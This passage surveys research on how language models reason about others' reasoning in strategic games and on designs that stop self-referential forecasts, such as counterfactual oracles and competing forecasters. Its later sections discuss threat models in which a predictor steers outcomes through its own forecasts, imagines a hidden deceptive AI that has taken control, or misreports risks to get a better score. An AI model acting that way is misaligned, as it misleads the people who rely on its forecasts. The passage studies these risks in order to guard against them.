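A developer can also control the depth from outside the model. *K-Level Reasoning* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure that has a language model simulate the other players in a game. At *K* = 1, the model sees the current situation and the history of play and chooses an action. At any higher *K*, the procedure first runs itself at *K* − 1 for each opponent, in a fresh session, to predict that opponent's action. The model then chooses its own action with those predictions in its prompt. The call at *K* = 1 supplies the base prediction, so *K* = 3 is a depth of 2.

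Zhang and colleagues tested this mainly on GPT-4. One test was a five-player guessing game with a target of 0.8 times the average. With *K* = 2, the model won 65% of rounds on average against opponents that used various prompting methods. It won 16% when it answered directly and at most 42% with the other methods. One of these methods asked it to predict its opponents' choices and make its own in a single prompt. In another game, players bid each day for enough water for one person and try to survive ten days. The model lasted 9.0 days on average with the procedure and 6.5 without it.

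In the guessing game, the model also seems to have carried out the levels roughly as intended, starting from a base that nobody specified. Zhang and colleagues' estimate of depth for direct answers implies an average first guess of about 47. Multiplying that by 0.8 once gives 38, and twice gives 30. The model's average guesses were 38.4 at *K* = 2 and 32.8 at *K* = 3.

A greater depth didn't always help. Moving from *K* = 2 to *K* = 3 lowered the win rate from 82% to 77% against opponents that simply answered, but raised it from 52% to 60% against opponents that used *K* = 2. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it helps to be one level ahead of the opponent, but that a second level may be too much. They ran only ten games per setting, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

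At *K* = 2, the procedure used about 125,000 tokens per guessing game, compared with 15,000 for direct answers. In the auction, it used 92,000, compared with 22,000. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure how many tokens each further level uses, but the number of calls to the model can be calculated from the procedure. With four opponents, one decision takes 1 call at *K* = 1, 5 at *K* = 2, 21 at *K* = 3 and 85 at *K* = 4, because each simulated opponent simulates four more players. Many of these calls are duplicates, so saving each player's predicted action at each level would reduce the total to 10 calls at *K* = 3 and 15 at *K* = 4, with five more for each further level.

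### A test with ten levels

A player's action reveals its depth only if different depths lead to different actions. Zhang and Sarkar (2026) point out in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* that a negotiation game in *K-Level Reasoning* does not meet this condition. In a simplified version, two players claim items from a shared pool and get nothing if their claims overlap. If a level-0 player claims some of the items, the best response is to claim all the rest. The best response to that is to claim the original items again, so levels 0 and 2 look identical. The congested road with *f*(*q*) = 1 − *q* has the same problem, because every even depth returns the base.

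Another weakness of published games is that models have probably read about them. Zhang and Sarkar therefore altered three known games and built a fourth, so that each depth they tested has a different action, with one exception at depth 10.

| Game | Rules | Correct actions, depths 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Modified 11–20 | Pick 50 to 70 and receive that amount, plus 24 for being 2 below the opponent or 8 for being 1 below | 70, 68, 66, … 50 |
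| All-pay auction | Bid 0 to 10 for a prize of 12. Both players pay their bids, and a tie splits the prize | 0, 1, 2, … 10 |
| Nash demand | Demand 1 to 20. Both demands succeed if they total 20 or less. Otherwise the lower one receives 80% and the other nothing | 20, 19, 18, … 11, 9 |
| Ring 11–20 | Five players in a circle pick 1 to 20 and receive that amount, plus 10 for being 3 below the left neighbour and 3 for being 7 above the right one | 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16, 13, 20 |

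In the ring game, a level-0 player ignores the bonuses and picks 20. A level-1 player expects 20 from both neighbours and picks 17, which earns 17 + 10 = 27. The same reasoning leads level 2 to pick 14 and level 3 to pick 11. A level-4 player, who expects 11, would earn only 18 by picking 8 and 20 by picking 20, but earns 18 + 3 = 21 by picking 18, so the sequence jumps up to 18. It jumps again from 12 to 19, and from 13 back to 20. A level-10 player therefore picks the same number as a level-0 player, and Zhang and Sarkar left depth 10 out of their results for this game.

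The jumps matter because in the other games a model could take a shortcut. After finding 70 and 68, for example, it could keep subtracting 2 without reasoning about anyone. In the ring game, subtracting 3 each time gives 8 at depth 4, but the correct answer is 18.

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen 3.6 27B) and asked them to show their reasoning. The opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the correct depths ran from 1 to 10, with 20 trials for each combination of model, game and depth. In one condition, the prompt described the opponent's level. In the other, the model could look up 30 of the opponent's past actions and had to infer the level. The researchers generated three sets of these histories, with different amounts of random variation. The table shows the percentage of correct actions in each condition, using the least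 noisy set.

| Model | Condition | Modified 11–20 | All-pay auction | Nash demand | Ring 11–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | Told the level | 91.0 | 92.5 | 83.5 | 86.0 |
| | Inferred it | 90.5 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | Told the level | 89.5 | 91.0 | 86.5 | 86.7 |
| | Inferred it | 80.5 | 18.0 | 0.5 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Told the level | 88.5 | 87.5 | 88.0 | 71.1 |
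| | Inferred it | 90.0 | 14.0 | 2.5 | 65.6 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Told the level | 49.0 | 54.0 | 49.0 | 41.1 |
| | Inferred it | 81.0 | 14.0 | 2.0 | 61.1 |

When told the level, three of the models were right in 71% to 93% of trials, and only Gemma tended to fail at the deepest levels. Sonnet was right about half the time, but it was within one level of the correct answer in at least 91% of trials in every game. Beyond depth 4, it usually stopped one level short, playing the move its opponent would play instead of the best response to that move.

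Zhang and Sarkar had another model, Claude Opus 4.8, extract the series of actions that each model wrote down, one per simulated level, and checked each step separately. Sonnet's individual best responses were correct, but it miscounted the levels, so its series was too short. The models' submitted actions also matched their stated beliefs. The prompts described opponents up to level 3 in words, such as "a deeply strategic thinker", and named the level directly from level 4 on. Sonnet's errors also began at level 4, so they might come from how it read the label "Level 4" rather than from the greater depth.

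When the models had to infer the level, accuracy ranged from about 90% in the modified 11–20 game to under 3% in the Nash demand game. In the 11–20 game at depth 10, they returned to the level-0 action of 70 in 64 of 80 trials, although their stated beliefs about the opponent were nearly always right. All four models did better in trials where their reasoning mentioned that the opponent was thinking about their own choice. Sonnet, for example, was right in 40% of those trials and 19% of the others. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't prompt for such reasoning.

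The low scores may reflect the scoring rule more than the models. An action counts as correct only if it is the best response to an opponent who never deviates, but the opponents in the histories did deviate. At depth 10 in the 11–20 game, the answer counted as correct is 50, which earns 74 if the opponent picks 52 and usually 50 otherwise. Picking 70 always earns at least 70, so 50 is better only if the opponent picks 52 more than five sixths of the time. Zhang and Sarkar's sampling formula gives 52 a probability of about 76%, so 50 earns 68.3 on average and 70 is the better choice. At depth 9, the answer counted as correct still earns more than picking 70 does, which may explain why the models retreated only at the last level.

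The difference is larger in the Nash demand game. Against the noisy level-3 opponent, the scored demand of 16 earns 5.7 on average, while a demand of 13 earns 9.4, because the opponent often asks for slightly less than its best response. In the auction, a bid of 5 against an opponent of the same level earns 5.9, while the scored bid of 4 earns 5.0. The models were within one level of the scored bid in 78% to 90% of auction trials, as we would expect if they were bidding a little extra for safety. Therefore, a model that averages over what the opponent might do, as it would with a prior over published forecasts, can choose well and still score close to zero.

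## How deeply language models assume others reason

When a prompt states how deeply an opponent reasons, several current models can work out the best response, even when the opponent reasons many levels deep. A model that has to predict a forecaster's *q* isn't told the forecaster's depth, so it must assume one. Researchers have mostly studied this assumption in games, where they leave out the opponent's level and infer what the model assumed from the move it makes.

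### Where models stop

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025), in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, tested eight models on three games. They first told the models how many levels deep to reason, and most could go much deeper than they later did on their own. They then let the models choose their own depth in a guessing game in which eleven players pick a number from 1,250 to 8,761, and the player closest to 90% of the average wins. They told each model that the other ten players were human and asked it to write out its reasoning one level at a time. If level-0 players average the midpoint, about 5,006, then levels 1 to 4 pick 4,505, 4,054, 3,649 and 3,284. Level 14 is the first to reach the equilibrium, where everyone picks 1,250.

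Across 100 trials per model, six of the eight models most often stopped at level 3 or 4. The exceptions were Mistral Small 3.2, at level 1, and o3-mini, at level 9. The estimated average levels in a cognitive hierarchy ranged from 3.3 to 7.1, well above the 1.5 that Camerer and colleagues suggest for people.

Some models worked out deeper levels than the one they used in their answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking did this in 37% of trials. In one trial it reached 3,285, estimated that most players would use one to three levels, and returned to 3,650. The depth it chose therefore seems to reflect its estimate of how deeply people reason rather than a limit on its own reasoning.

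However, the written steps are an imperfect guide to depth. In another trial, the same model labeled 3,650 as level 2 instead of level 3. o3-mini's answers most often matched level 9, but it wrote only about three steps on average, so the steps cannot fully explain how it reached those answers. The prompt also explained what levels 0 and 1 assume, so the experiment shows how far models take this kind of reasoning once it is suggested, but not whether they would start it unprompted.

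### People, other models and copies

Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli also varied who the other players were, using the standard guessing game with numbers from 0 to 100 and a target of two thirds of the average. The prompt again described the levels, starting from a level-0 player who picks the midpoint. The table gives each model's most common level. "Equilibrium" means the model directly chose zero, the game's fixed point.

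| Model | Unspecified opponents | Humans | Language models | Experts | Itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2 | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 3 | 2 | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| DeepSeek R1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| o3-mini | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | equilibrium |
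| DeepSeek V3 | equilibrium | 4 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3 | 3 | equilibrium | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | equilibrium | 2 | equilibrium | 5 | equilibrium |

Against humans, seven of the eight models chose level 2 or 3. Against other language models, three went one or two levels deeper and five chose the equilibrium. Some reasoned that language models learn from human data and so would probably think one level further than people do. People seem to make a similar distinction. According to *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), more people chose zero against language models than against other people, and most of them said they expected the models to reason all the way to zero.

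When playing against copies of itself, every model chose the equilibrium answer of zero. This is the most relevant result for recursive prediction, because it suggests that models truncate the recursion for people but look for a fixed point when the other predictor is a copy. The switch makes sense because copies reason to the same depth, whereas truncation assumes that the other players stop one level earlier. If all eleven players pick the level-2 answer of 22, two thirds of the average is 14.7. Zero is the only number that equals two thirds of the average when everyone picks it. Choosing zero isn't necessary to win the prize, though, since eleven identical answers tie whatever the number is.

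Hubinger and colleagues consider solving for a fixed point more dangerous than approximating one, so it matters whether models solve for one when they predict themselves. But the guessing game has only one fixed point, and a model that simulated ten levels would also get close to it, at 0.9. We therefore can't infer from the result whether a model would choose 0.02 or 0.70 for the bank with the sharp threshold. A model may also just remember that zero is the textbook answer to the game.

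### Games where the levels never settle

In the second game, two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels and receive what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other gets 20 more. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on down to 11, where the best response is 20 again. Level-by-level reasoning therefore cycles. In the only equilibrium, players choose at random, picking 15 and 16 with probability 25% each, and 17, 18, 19 and 20 with probabilities of 20%, 15%, 10% and 5%. Each of these numbers earns 20 shekels on average against a player who chooses this way.

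None of the models followed the cycle of best responses. Several used equilibrium reasoning, especially against experts, and picked numbers between 15 and 20. But they kept picking the same one or two numbers instead of randomising, and raising the temperature from 0.25 to 0.75 made little difference. In one explanation, o3-mini said that all six numbers earn the same and chose 15 as the natural focal point. Other models did not use equilibrium reasoning and picked numbers at the ends of the range. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) found similar rigidity in rock-paper-scissors, where best responses also cycle. The models it tested switched moves after wins and losses much as people do, but they did so more rigidly and adapted less to changes in the game.

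A model can mention the Nash equilibrium without playing it. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli counted how many of each model's 500 explanations contained the word "Nash". DeepSeek V3 used it in 466, but picked a number outside the equilibrium range in 363 of those. DeepSeek R1 used it in 345 and picked a number outside the range in only 13 of those.

Always picking 15 isn't self-consistent either, because an opponent who expects 15 can pick 14 and earn 34. Similarly, a firm "yes" or "no" about whether the road will be congested becomes wrong once drivers act on it. A model that assigns the right probabilities but always chooses the most probable option would still be easy to predict and contradict.

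The third game was new, so the models could not have read about it. Each player chooses one of six actions, and both receive the same payoff, which depends on the pair of actions. Starting from random play, the model's best action is different at each level from 1 to 6. Above level 6, it alternates between two actions, which belong to two equilibria worth 94 and 96. Truncated simulation therefore ends at one equilibrium or the other depending on whether the depth is odd or even. Against experts, the models' choices leaned towards the response with the highest value.

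Of the three games, this one is most like the threshold bank, because it also has two fixed points. But both players prefer the equilibrium with the higher payoff, which gives them an obvious way to choose. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy might likewise choose the forecast with the higher expected score, which for the weaker bank was the one that causes a run.

### Lower estimates from other games

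In *CHBench*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2025) found much shallower reasoning. They had six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, play 15 two-player games against each other, with 30 rounds per game, then fitted both a level-k model and a Poisson cognitive hierarchy to the choices. Average depths ranged from 0.66 to 1.13 in the level-k fit and from 0.44 to 1.25 in the Poisson fit. The two fits also ranked the models differently, with Llama 3.1 70B first in one and third in the other.

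The hierarchy stopped at four levels, 0 to 3, because adding a fifth hardly improved the fit. Levels 3 and 4 predicted almost identical strategies, so the games may not have been able to distinguish deeper reasoning. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, players at every level from 1 upwards defect. The low average levels therefore don't show that the models were unable to reason further.

Showing the models the history of play raised the average estimated depth of all six in both fits. Letting each player first consult an adviser, another instance of the same model, lowered it for five of the six.

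Two more studies found shallow reasoning. In *Game-theory behaviour of large language models*, Lu (2025) had several types of language model play the guessing game against each other and estimated depths between 0 and 1, lower than in experiments with people. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran tournaments in which two players each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states, and whoever sends more trips to a state wins it. An even split counts as level 0, and each higher level gives up one more state to strengthen the others. Among 207 strategies from models and 207 from people, 27.1% of the models' strategies were at level 0, compared with 6.8% of the human ones, and the human strategies won more often.

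However, the models in that tournament ranged from one with a billion parameters to GPT-5. The published scores imply that the average human strategy earned about 238 of a possible 413 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294, and Grok 4, GPT-5 and o3 also beat the human average, so the contrast with people comes mostly from the weaker models. Deeper reasoning didn't always help. Level 4 strategies did best, and strategies that gave up more states than that did no better than an even split once models had joined the tournament.

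### Does a model work out its depth or remember it?

Depth may vary this much between games because models don't calculate it. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) suggests that a model retrieves a level of reasoning that its training has tied to a type of game, then keeps to it. The tests used the Qwen 2.5 family, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. In the guessing game, people's choices spread over several levels, but each model mostly chose one or two numbers. Raising the temperature spread the guesses more widely around those numbers but didn't add guesses at other levels.

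Larger models mostly guessed lower, but the largest picked 44.44 at every temperature. That matches two levels of reasoning from a base of 100, since 100 × ⅔ × ⅔ ≈ 44.44. From a base of 50, one level would give 33.33, so the model seems not to have completed even one.

A ten-round game tested whether models revise their expectations. Four players each receive 20 tokens per round, and each token contributed gives every player 0.4 tokens, so an individual does best by keeping everything. People start by contributing about half their tokens and give 0.91 fewer each round, while the models' average contributions rose slightly at every model size. The largest model contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but at all temperatures except one, it did not contribute less when told that a round was the last. Teo notes that larger models in another benchmark do stop cooperating in the last round,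 so this result may apply only to small models.

Teo's earlier theoretical paper, *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), discusses why people and models would stop at different depths. People usually manage one or two levels because of limited working memory and attention, time pressure and emotion. A model's limits are its computing budget, its context window and the content of its training text. If that text includes the solution to a game, the model can retrieve it without reasoning through any levels. Teo predicts that models' errors, unlike people's, will depend on computing budget and the wording of the question, but not on who the opponent is.

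The evidence on these predictions is mixed. In *Strategizing with AI*, Alekseenko, Dagaev and colleagues (2025) rewrote the rules of the guessing game with synonyms, and GPT-4o mini's average guess rose from 22.2 (level 2) to 33.5 (level 1). This fits the prediction about wording. But all eight models that Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli tested changed their depth when the prompt named a different opponent, which the theory doesn't predict. Against people, none of these models usually guessed zero, the game's famous solution, which suggests that models don't simply retrieve it.

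### How wrong models are about people

Alekseenko and colleagues compared models with people by repeating 16 versions of the guessing game from earlier experiments, with 50 answers from each of five models. In the best-known version, from 1995, students averaged 36.7, while the models' averages ranged from 2.8 for Llama 4 Maverick to 22.2 for GPT-4o mini. Alekseenko and colleagues conclude that models assume more sophisticated opponents than human players do.

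Comparing these averages can exaggerate the error, though. A model that perfectly predicted the students' average of 36.7 would guess two thirds of it, 24.5. If we assume that each model gave its best response to what it expected, dividing its average guess by two thirds gives the average it expected from the others. The table shows these expected averages for three groups of people in games with 18 players.

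| Model | Students of various subjects | First-year economics students | Game theory conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual human average | 36.7 | 29.3 | 19.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 33.4 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| GPT-4o | 33.0 | 39.2 | 30.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.3 | 30.8 | 23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.3 | 35.0 | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4.2 | 23.9 | 1.1 |

All five models underestimated the average guess of students of various subjects, by between 3 and 33 points, which means they overestimated how far these students reasoned. The two GPT models were nearly right. For first-year economists, four of the five models expected too high an average, and only Llama consistently overestimated how far people reasoned. All five models expected the economists to guess higher than the students of various subjects, but the economists actually guessed lower.

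These figures depend on the assumption that each model gave a best response. The prompt told each model that its opponents had the same skills and knowledge as it did, so a model may have tried to answer like a participant instead of beating its opponents. In that case its guess should be close to the human average rather than the best response to it, and the errors for the first group are 14 to 34 points.

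The human average also varies between groups. *Visibility Design and Strategic Reasoning* (2026) lists three newspaper contests with the same rules, in which readers' average guesses ranged from 18.9 to 25.5. Claude's implied expectation of 24.3 was 12 points too low for the students in 1995 but would have been about right for one of the newspapers.

More recent models have not solved the problem. In *BehaviorBench*, Huang, Xie and colleagues (2026) entered 20 models into recorded guessing games between people. The best won 17% of their sessions, which may still be better than a typical player, since a winner has to beat the whole group. Stronger reasoning brought no clear advantage. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason at length before it answers, won 17%, compared with 16% for Claude Opus 5 and 10% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

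Language models also underestimate how much people differ. Across nine tasks that included games and personality surveys, the six general-purpose models that Huang and colleagues examined most closely produced only 53% to 70% of the variation in human answers. Their averages were closer to the human ones, within half a standard deviation. For the threshold bank, too little variation could matter more than a wrong average. Suppose that forecasters' published forecasts follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.10. About 16% of them are at or above the threshold of 0.4, and the bank's overall chance of failure is 0.128. A model with the right mean but only 53% of the spread puts 3% of forecasts at or above the threshold and estimates the chance of failure at 0.040.

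*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes experiments on business decisions in which language models stood in for human subjects. On average, the models' decisions were closer to optimal than people's. In one experiment, participants predicted the next value in a series. When the series was stable, the best forecasters would have ignored sudden changes, but people adjusted their next forecast by 59% of each surprise. All the models reacted less than people did. A model that expected people to forecast as these models did would underestimate how strongly people react to bad news about a bank.

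### From choosing a number to forecasting an event

Most of these experiments ask a model to choose an action that beats other players, which is a different task from forecasting an event that the forecast affects. In the guessing game, a player does best by reasoning exactly one level deeper than the others. A forecaster whose copy publishes the same number gains nothing by reasoning a level deeper, and instead needs a fixed point, meaning a forecast that is still accurate once its own effect is counted.

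The effect of choosing the wrong depth also varies between situations. In the guessing game, a model that stops at level 3 instead of level 2 guesses 14.8 instead of 22.2. On the congested road with *f*(*q*) = 0.9 − 0.8*q* and a base of 0.9, the same mistake changes the forecast from 0.756 to 0.295. At the threshold bank it changes nothing, because only the base prediction matters. In their prompt for the standard guessing game, Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli supplied the base by telling models that level-0 players pick the midpoint. Their experiment with different opponents therefore measured how many levels models add to a given starting point, but not which starting point a model would choose for a bank.

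## Training and question designs that end the recursion

Developers can design the training data, the question or the reward so that the recursion stops at a base prediction they choose, rather than one the model happened to learn. Researchers have proposed stopping it at human text, at a world in which nobody reads the forecast, at the consequences of a particular action, or at an event that everyone can observe.

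### Models in ordered groups

In a 2022 essay, Treutlein suggests sorting models into ordered groups. Group 0 learns only from text that people wrote, group 1 learns from the output of group 0, and each later group learns only from the groups before it.

If a model's own output becomes part of its training text, several different models might each match the text that results from using it, or none might. In the ordered design, people finish writing the training text for group 0 before anyone trains that group, and each group's output is complete before anyone trains the next. Each group therefore has exactly one target distribution. A model that simulates whoever wrote its training text simulates only people or models from earlier groups, so the chain of simulations ends with people.

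For the threshold bank, the chain works like a truncated simulation carried out in the world, with one level per group and human text as the base. Whether depositors run still depends on that base. Suppose group 0 learns from human forecasters, 30% of whom publish alarming numbers, and answers 0.224. If a newspaper publishes that answer, depositors stay calm, and later reports show that such banks fail 2% of the time. Group 1 and every later group then learn 0.02. If 60% of the forecasters had published alarming numbers, group 0 would have answered 0.428, depositors would have run, and every later group would have learned 0.70.

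The design gives each group a definite target but doesn't make its forecasts correct once people read them. On the congested road, successive groups learn the same alternating forecasts that truncated simulation gave. Each group correctly predicts the traffic that its predecessor's forecast produced, but its own forecast then changes the traffic and turns out wrong.

The order also applies only to training. When people publish a group 3 model's forecasts, the model may or may not treat its own output as part of the world it predicts. Treutlein expected a strict hierarchy to break the dependence between models if each model knew its place in the hierarchy. A reader replied that a model would still have an incentive to steer its output whenever someone asked it to simulate itself.

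Human text is also becoming harder to find. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million web pages and estimated that 24% of those available in August 2026 contained text that AI had written or edited. The share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. It ranges from 11.6% on the most widely linked sites to 27.5% on the least linked.

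Developers could try to filter out AI text, but detectors make mistakes. One detector that Visokay and colleagues tested caught only 15% of the AI text in a multilingual benchmark. At that rate, a filter would reduce a 24% share to about 21%. Even after they corrected for such errors, their estimates of the AI share for 2019 were between 0.8% and 4.9%, although language models wrote hardly any web text then. Using only text from before 2022 would be safer, but group 0 would then have no information about later events.

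Hubinger and colleagues discuss removing AI output from training data so that a model learns never to predict an AI author. They point out that if any AI text gets through, that rule no longer fits the data, so the model is unlikely to learn it. Text written by people can also pass on a model's predictions, since human forecasters read models' published output.

### What happens along the chain

A model trained on the output of earlier models can be worse than they were. When this decline continues over several generations, researchers call it model collapse. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error that build up: each generation learns from a limited sample, the model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training may not find the best version of the model.

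In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, Riis (2026) calculates exactly how limited samples affect simple models that predict each word from the few words before it. A rare word's frequency stays the same on average but drifts by chance. If the word has frequency *p* and the next generation's text contains *M* words, the probability that it does not appear is (1 − *p*)ᴹ. Once missing, the word never returns if new text completely replaces the old and the model gives no probability to words it has not seen.

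The same arithmetic applies to reports of rare events. Suppose one report in 10,000 describes a bank run and each group writes 10,000 reports. Each group then has a 37% chance of describing no runs, in which case the next group would learn that runs don't happen.

Larger models lose rare forms too. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) tested two models of about 7 billion parameters in chains of ten generations. Each generation was a fresh copy of the original model, fine-tuned on 50,000 passages from the previous generation. With LLaMA-2, the rarest quarter of sentence constructions kept 32% of its original diversity, while the most common quarter kept 88%.

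Guo and colleagues also measured how systematically the form of a sentence reflected its meaning. This score fell from 0.41 to 0.31 when the chain started from ordinary text, and from 0.52 to 0.33 when it started from artificially regular text. They consider this consistent with convergence to the learner's prior. If so, a long chain of groups would gradually replace the human base with the models' own tendencies. But Zhu and Griffiths warn that neural networks are not ideal Bayesian learners, so such a chain may degenerate instead.

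The speed of the decline is less certain than early experiments suggested. *Break Step* (Liu and Han, 2026) traced one kind of rapid collapse to reusing the same random seed when generating text. The seed determines the random numbers that the software uses to choose each word. If every request in every generation uses the same seed, the random numbers keep favoring the same words, and training makes those words more likely each time.

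With the same seed throughout, the share of distinct four-word sequences in one small model's output fell from 0.98 to 0.15 in three generations. The share ended at 0.95 when each generation had a new seed, and stayed above 0.99 when each request had its own. Without repeated seeds, five of the eight models that Liu and Han tested drifted slowly, but the other three became incoherent within three generations, so better sampling does not always prevent collapse. Liu and Han found signs of repeated seeds in the published data of one earlier study but did not check how many other studies have the same problem.

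Keeping the original text in the training data seems to help most. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained sequences of small language models on children's stories. When each model's stories replaced the previous dataset, the error on held-out stories rose with every generation. When the new stories were added to the old ones, the error stayed level or fell. The error also rose, though more slowly, when the dataset grew but contained only the latest model's stories, so a larger dataset alone was not enough.

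Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this for linear models. If new data replace old data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, new data make up 1/*i* of the total in round *i*, and that round adds about 1/*i*² as much error as the first. Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, the total error stays bounded. One weakness of the experiment is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories, so it tests whether keeping the original data helps, but not whether those data have to be written by humans.

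Taken literally, Treutlein's design trains later groups only on model output, which is riskier than including human text as well. Developers could add the original human text to every group's training data without bringing back the loop, because that text no longer changes.

Selecting what later groups learn from can also help. In the experiment by Guo and colleagues, keeping the 70% of passages that a larger model rated most informative and consistent raised the final score for systematic form from 0.31 to 0.48, while keeping a random 70% made almost no difference. Riis's theory similarly predicts that deeper structure survives when publishers select for quality or correctness. The obvious way to select forecasts is by whether they came true, but at the threshold bank a published forecast of 0.70 would come true as easily as one of 0.02.

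### Asking about a world without the forecast

People can also leave the training data unchanged and ask what would happen if nobody read the answer. Treutlein describes Stuart Armstrong's version of this, the counterfactual oracle. After the oracle makes a forecast, a random draw decides whether people use it. Most of the time they read and use the forecast but don't reward the oracle for it. Occasionally they ignore the forecast, wait for the outcome, and reward the oracle for accuracy.

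Suppose a regulator hides a random 5% of the forecasts for the threshold bank and scores the oracle only on those. Depositors stay calm when they see no forecast, so 2% of the banks in the scored cases fail. The oracle's best answer is therefore 0.02, and it gains nothing by predicting a run. The base of the recursion is now the outcome when depositors see no forecast, which the regulator can observe directly whenever a forecast is hidden.

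The answer can be badly wrong once people read it. Suppose drivers who hear no forecast behave as if the road will be clear, so it becomes congested with probability 0.9. The oracle correctly answers 0.9. If a radio station broadcasts this as an ordinary forecast, drivers avoid the road and the probability falls to 0.18. Listeners need to understand that 0.9 is the probability of congestion when no forecast is broadcast.

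Ordinary pretraining rewards a model in much the same way, but Treutlein notes that this doesn't guarantee how the model will behave on new prompts. Hubinger and colleagues therefore consider setting the condition in the prompt, by including evidence that people ignored the model's output.

They argue that people rarely ignore a powerful forecaster, so a model might look for a strange explanation, such as a deceptive AI that has already taken control. A better prompt would describe people who had committed in advance to let a random number decide whether to read the forecast, so that ignoring it would be unsurprising. However, the model might suspect that someone had tampered with the random number, and no evidence in a prompt can rule that out. The simulated people might also notice how unlikely their situation is and conclude that they are in a simulation, which could change their behavior.

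Their main objection is that other predictors may still be predicting the model. Suppose nobody reads the model's forecast for the threshold bank, but a rival company publishes its estimate of what the model would have said. If the estimate is accurate, depositors react to the same number as before, so 0.02 and 0.70 are again both correct answers. Removing the model from the imagined world doesn't solve this if similar models remain, because their forecasts would probably resemble the model's.

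Hubinger and colleagues conclude that the imagined world should contain no powerful AI systems at all. A prompt could describe a disaster that destroyed the factories that make computer chips, for example. But a prompt can supply only evidence, and evidence of an unlikely event has another possible explanation. Suppose the model gives a 1% probability to a hidden, hostile AI that would fake whatever evidence the prompt contains, and a 0.1% probability to seeing that evidence otherwise. By Bayes' rule, the probability of the hidden AI rises to

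0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001) = 0.91

The model would then mostly predict what a hostile AI would want people to read. The condition therefore has to be more probable than the hostile AI, and developers may not know what probability the model assigns to either.

Questions about the past avoid some of these difficulties, since a forecast can't change what has already happened. Developers could ask about the period between the model's last training data and its creation, but this limits them to recent events. They could instead describe a different past, in which AI never advanced, but the model's answers may still follow the history in its training data. In either case, the model's own existence may affect its forecast. It may predict only histories that lead to its creation, and might even predict that this happens before the period in question ends. Similar models can also create a dependence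 without any influence on the past, because the model may predict that their forecasts will match its own.

A more ambitious aim is a consequence-blind predictor, which never considers how a prediction affects its own chance of being right, whatever the question. This would end the recursion without an imagined world, but Hubinger and colleagues find it hard even to list the effects that the predictor would have to ignore. A forecast can influence its readers, other AI systems that anticipate it, and the number and kind of questions people ask next. It can also be correlated with the forecasts of similar models.

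A model that uses causal decision theory would partly end the recursion, because it would consider only what an action causes and ignore what the action reveals about copies of the model. A stricter variant also assumes that other agents will not respond to the action. Nobody knows how to make training produce a particular decision theory, and Hubinger and colleagues are unsure whether the concept describes how a predictive model works. They are generally pessimistic about asking models to imagine that people ignore their outputs, and somewhat more hopeful about asking them to imagine worlds where such models don't exist.

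### Forecasters in competition

Another approach is to ask what would happen after each possible response to a forecast, then choose among the responses. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. No single forecast is correct for these patients, because a forecast above 70% brings extra care and lowers the risk to 20%, while any other forecast leaves it at 90%.

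A forecaster that minimises expected squared error predicts exactly 70%, so the patient gets no extra care and is most likely to die. The expected error of this forecast is (0.7 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.13, while any forecast that brings extra care has an expected error of more than 0.41.

The hospital could instead ask for two forecasts, one of the patient's risk with extra care (20%) and one of the risk without it (90%). Neither risk depends on what the forecaster says, so the recursion ends because the forecaster no longer has to predict the effect of its own forecast. But the forecaster can still influence which action the hospital takes. If it answers honestly, the patient gets extra care and the expected squared error is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If it claims that extra care would raise the risk to 95%, the hospital withholds the care and scores only the honest 90% forecast, which has an expected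 squared error of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can remove this incentive for a single forecaster if the hospital always chooses the action that looks best.

Hudson solves the problem by having at least two forecasters compete. Each is rewarded with its own accuracy score minus the others' average score, so the rewards add up to zero. The hospital considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and chooses the action with the best one.

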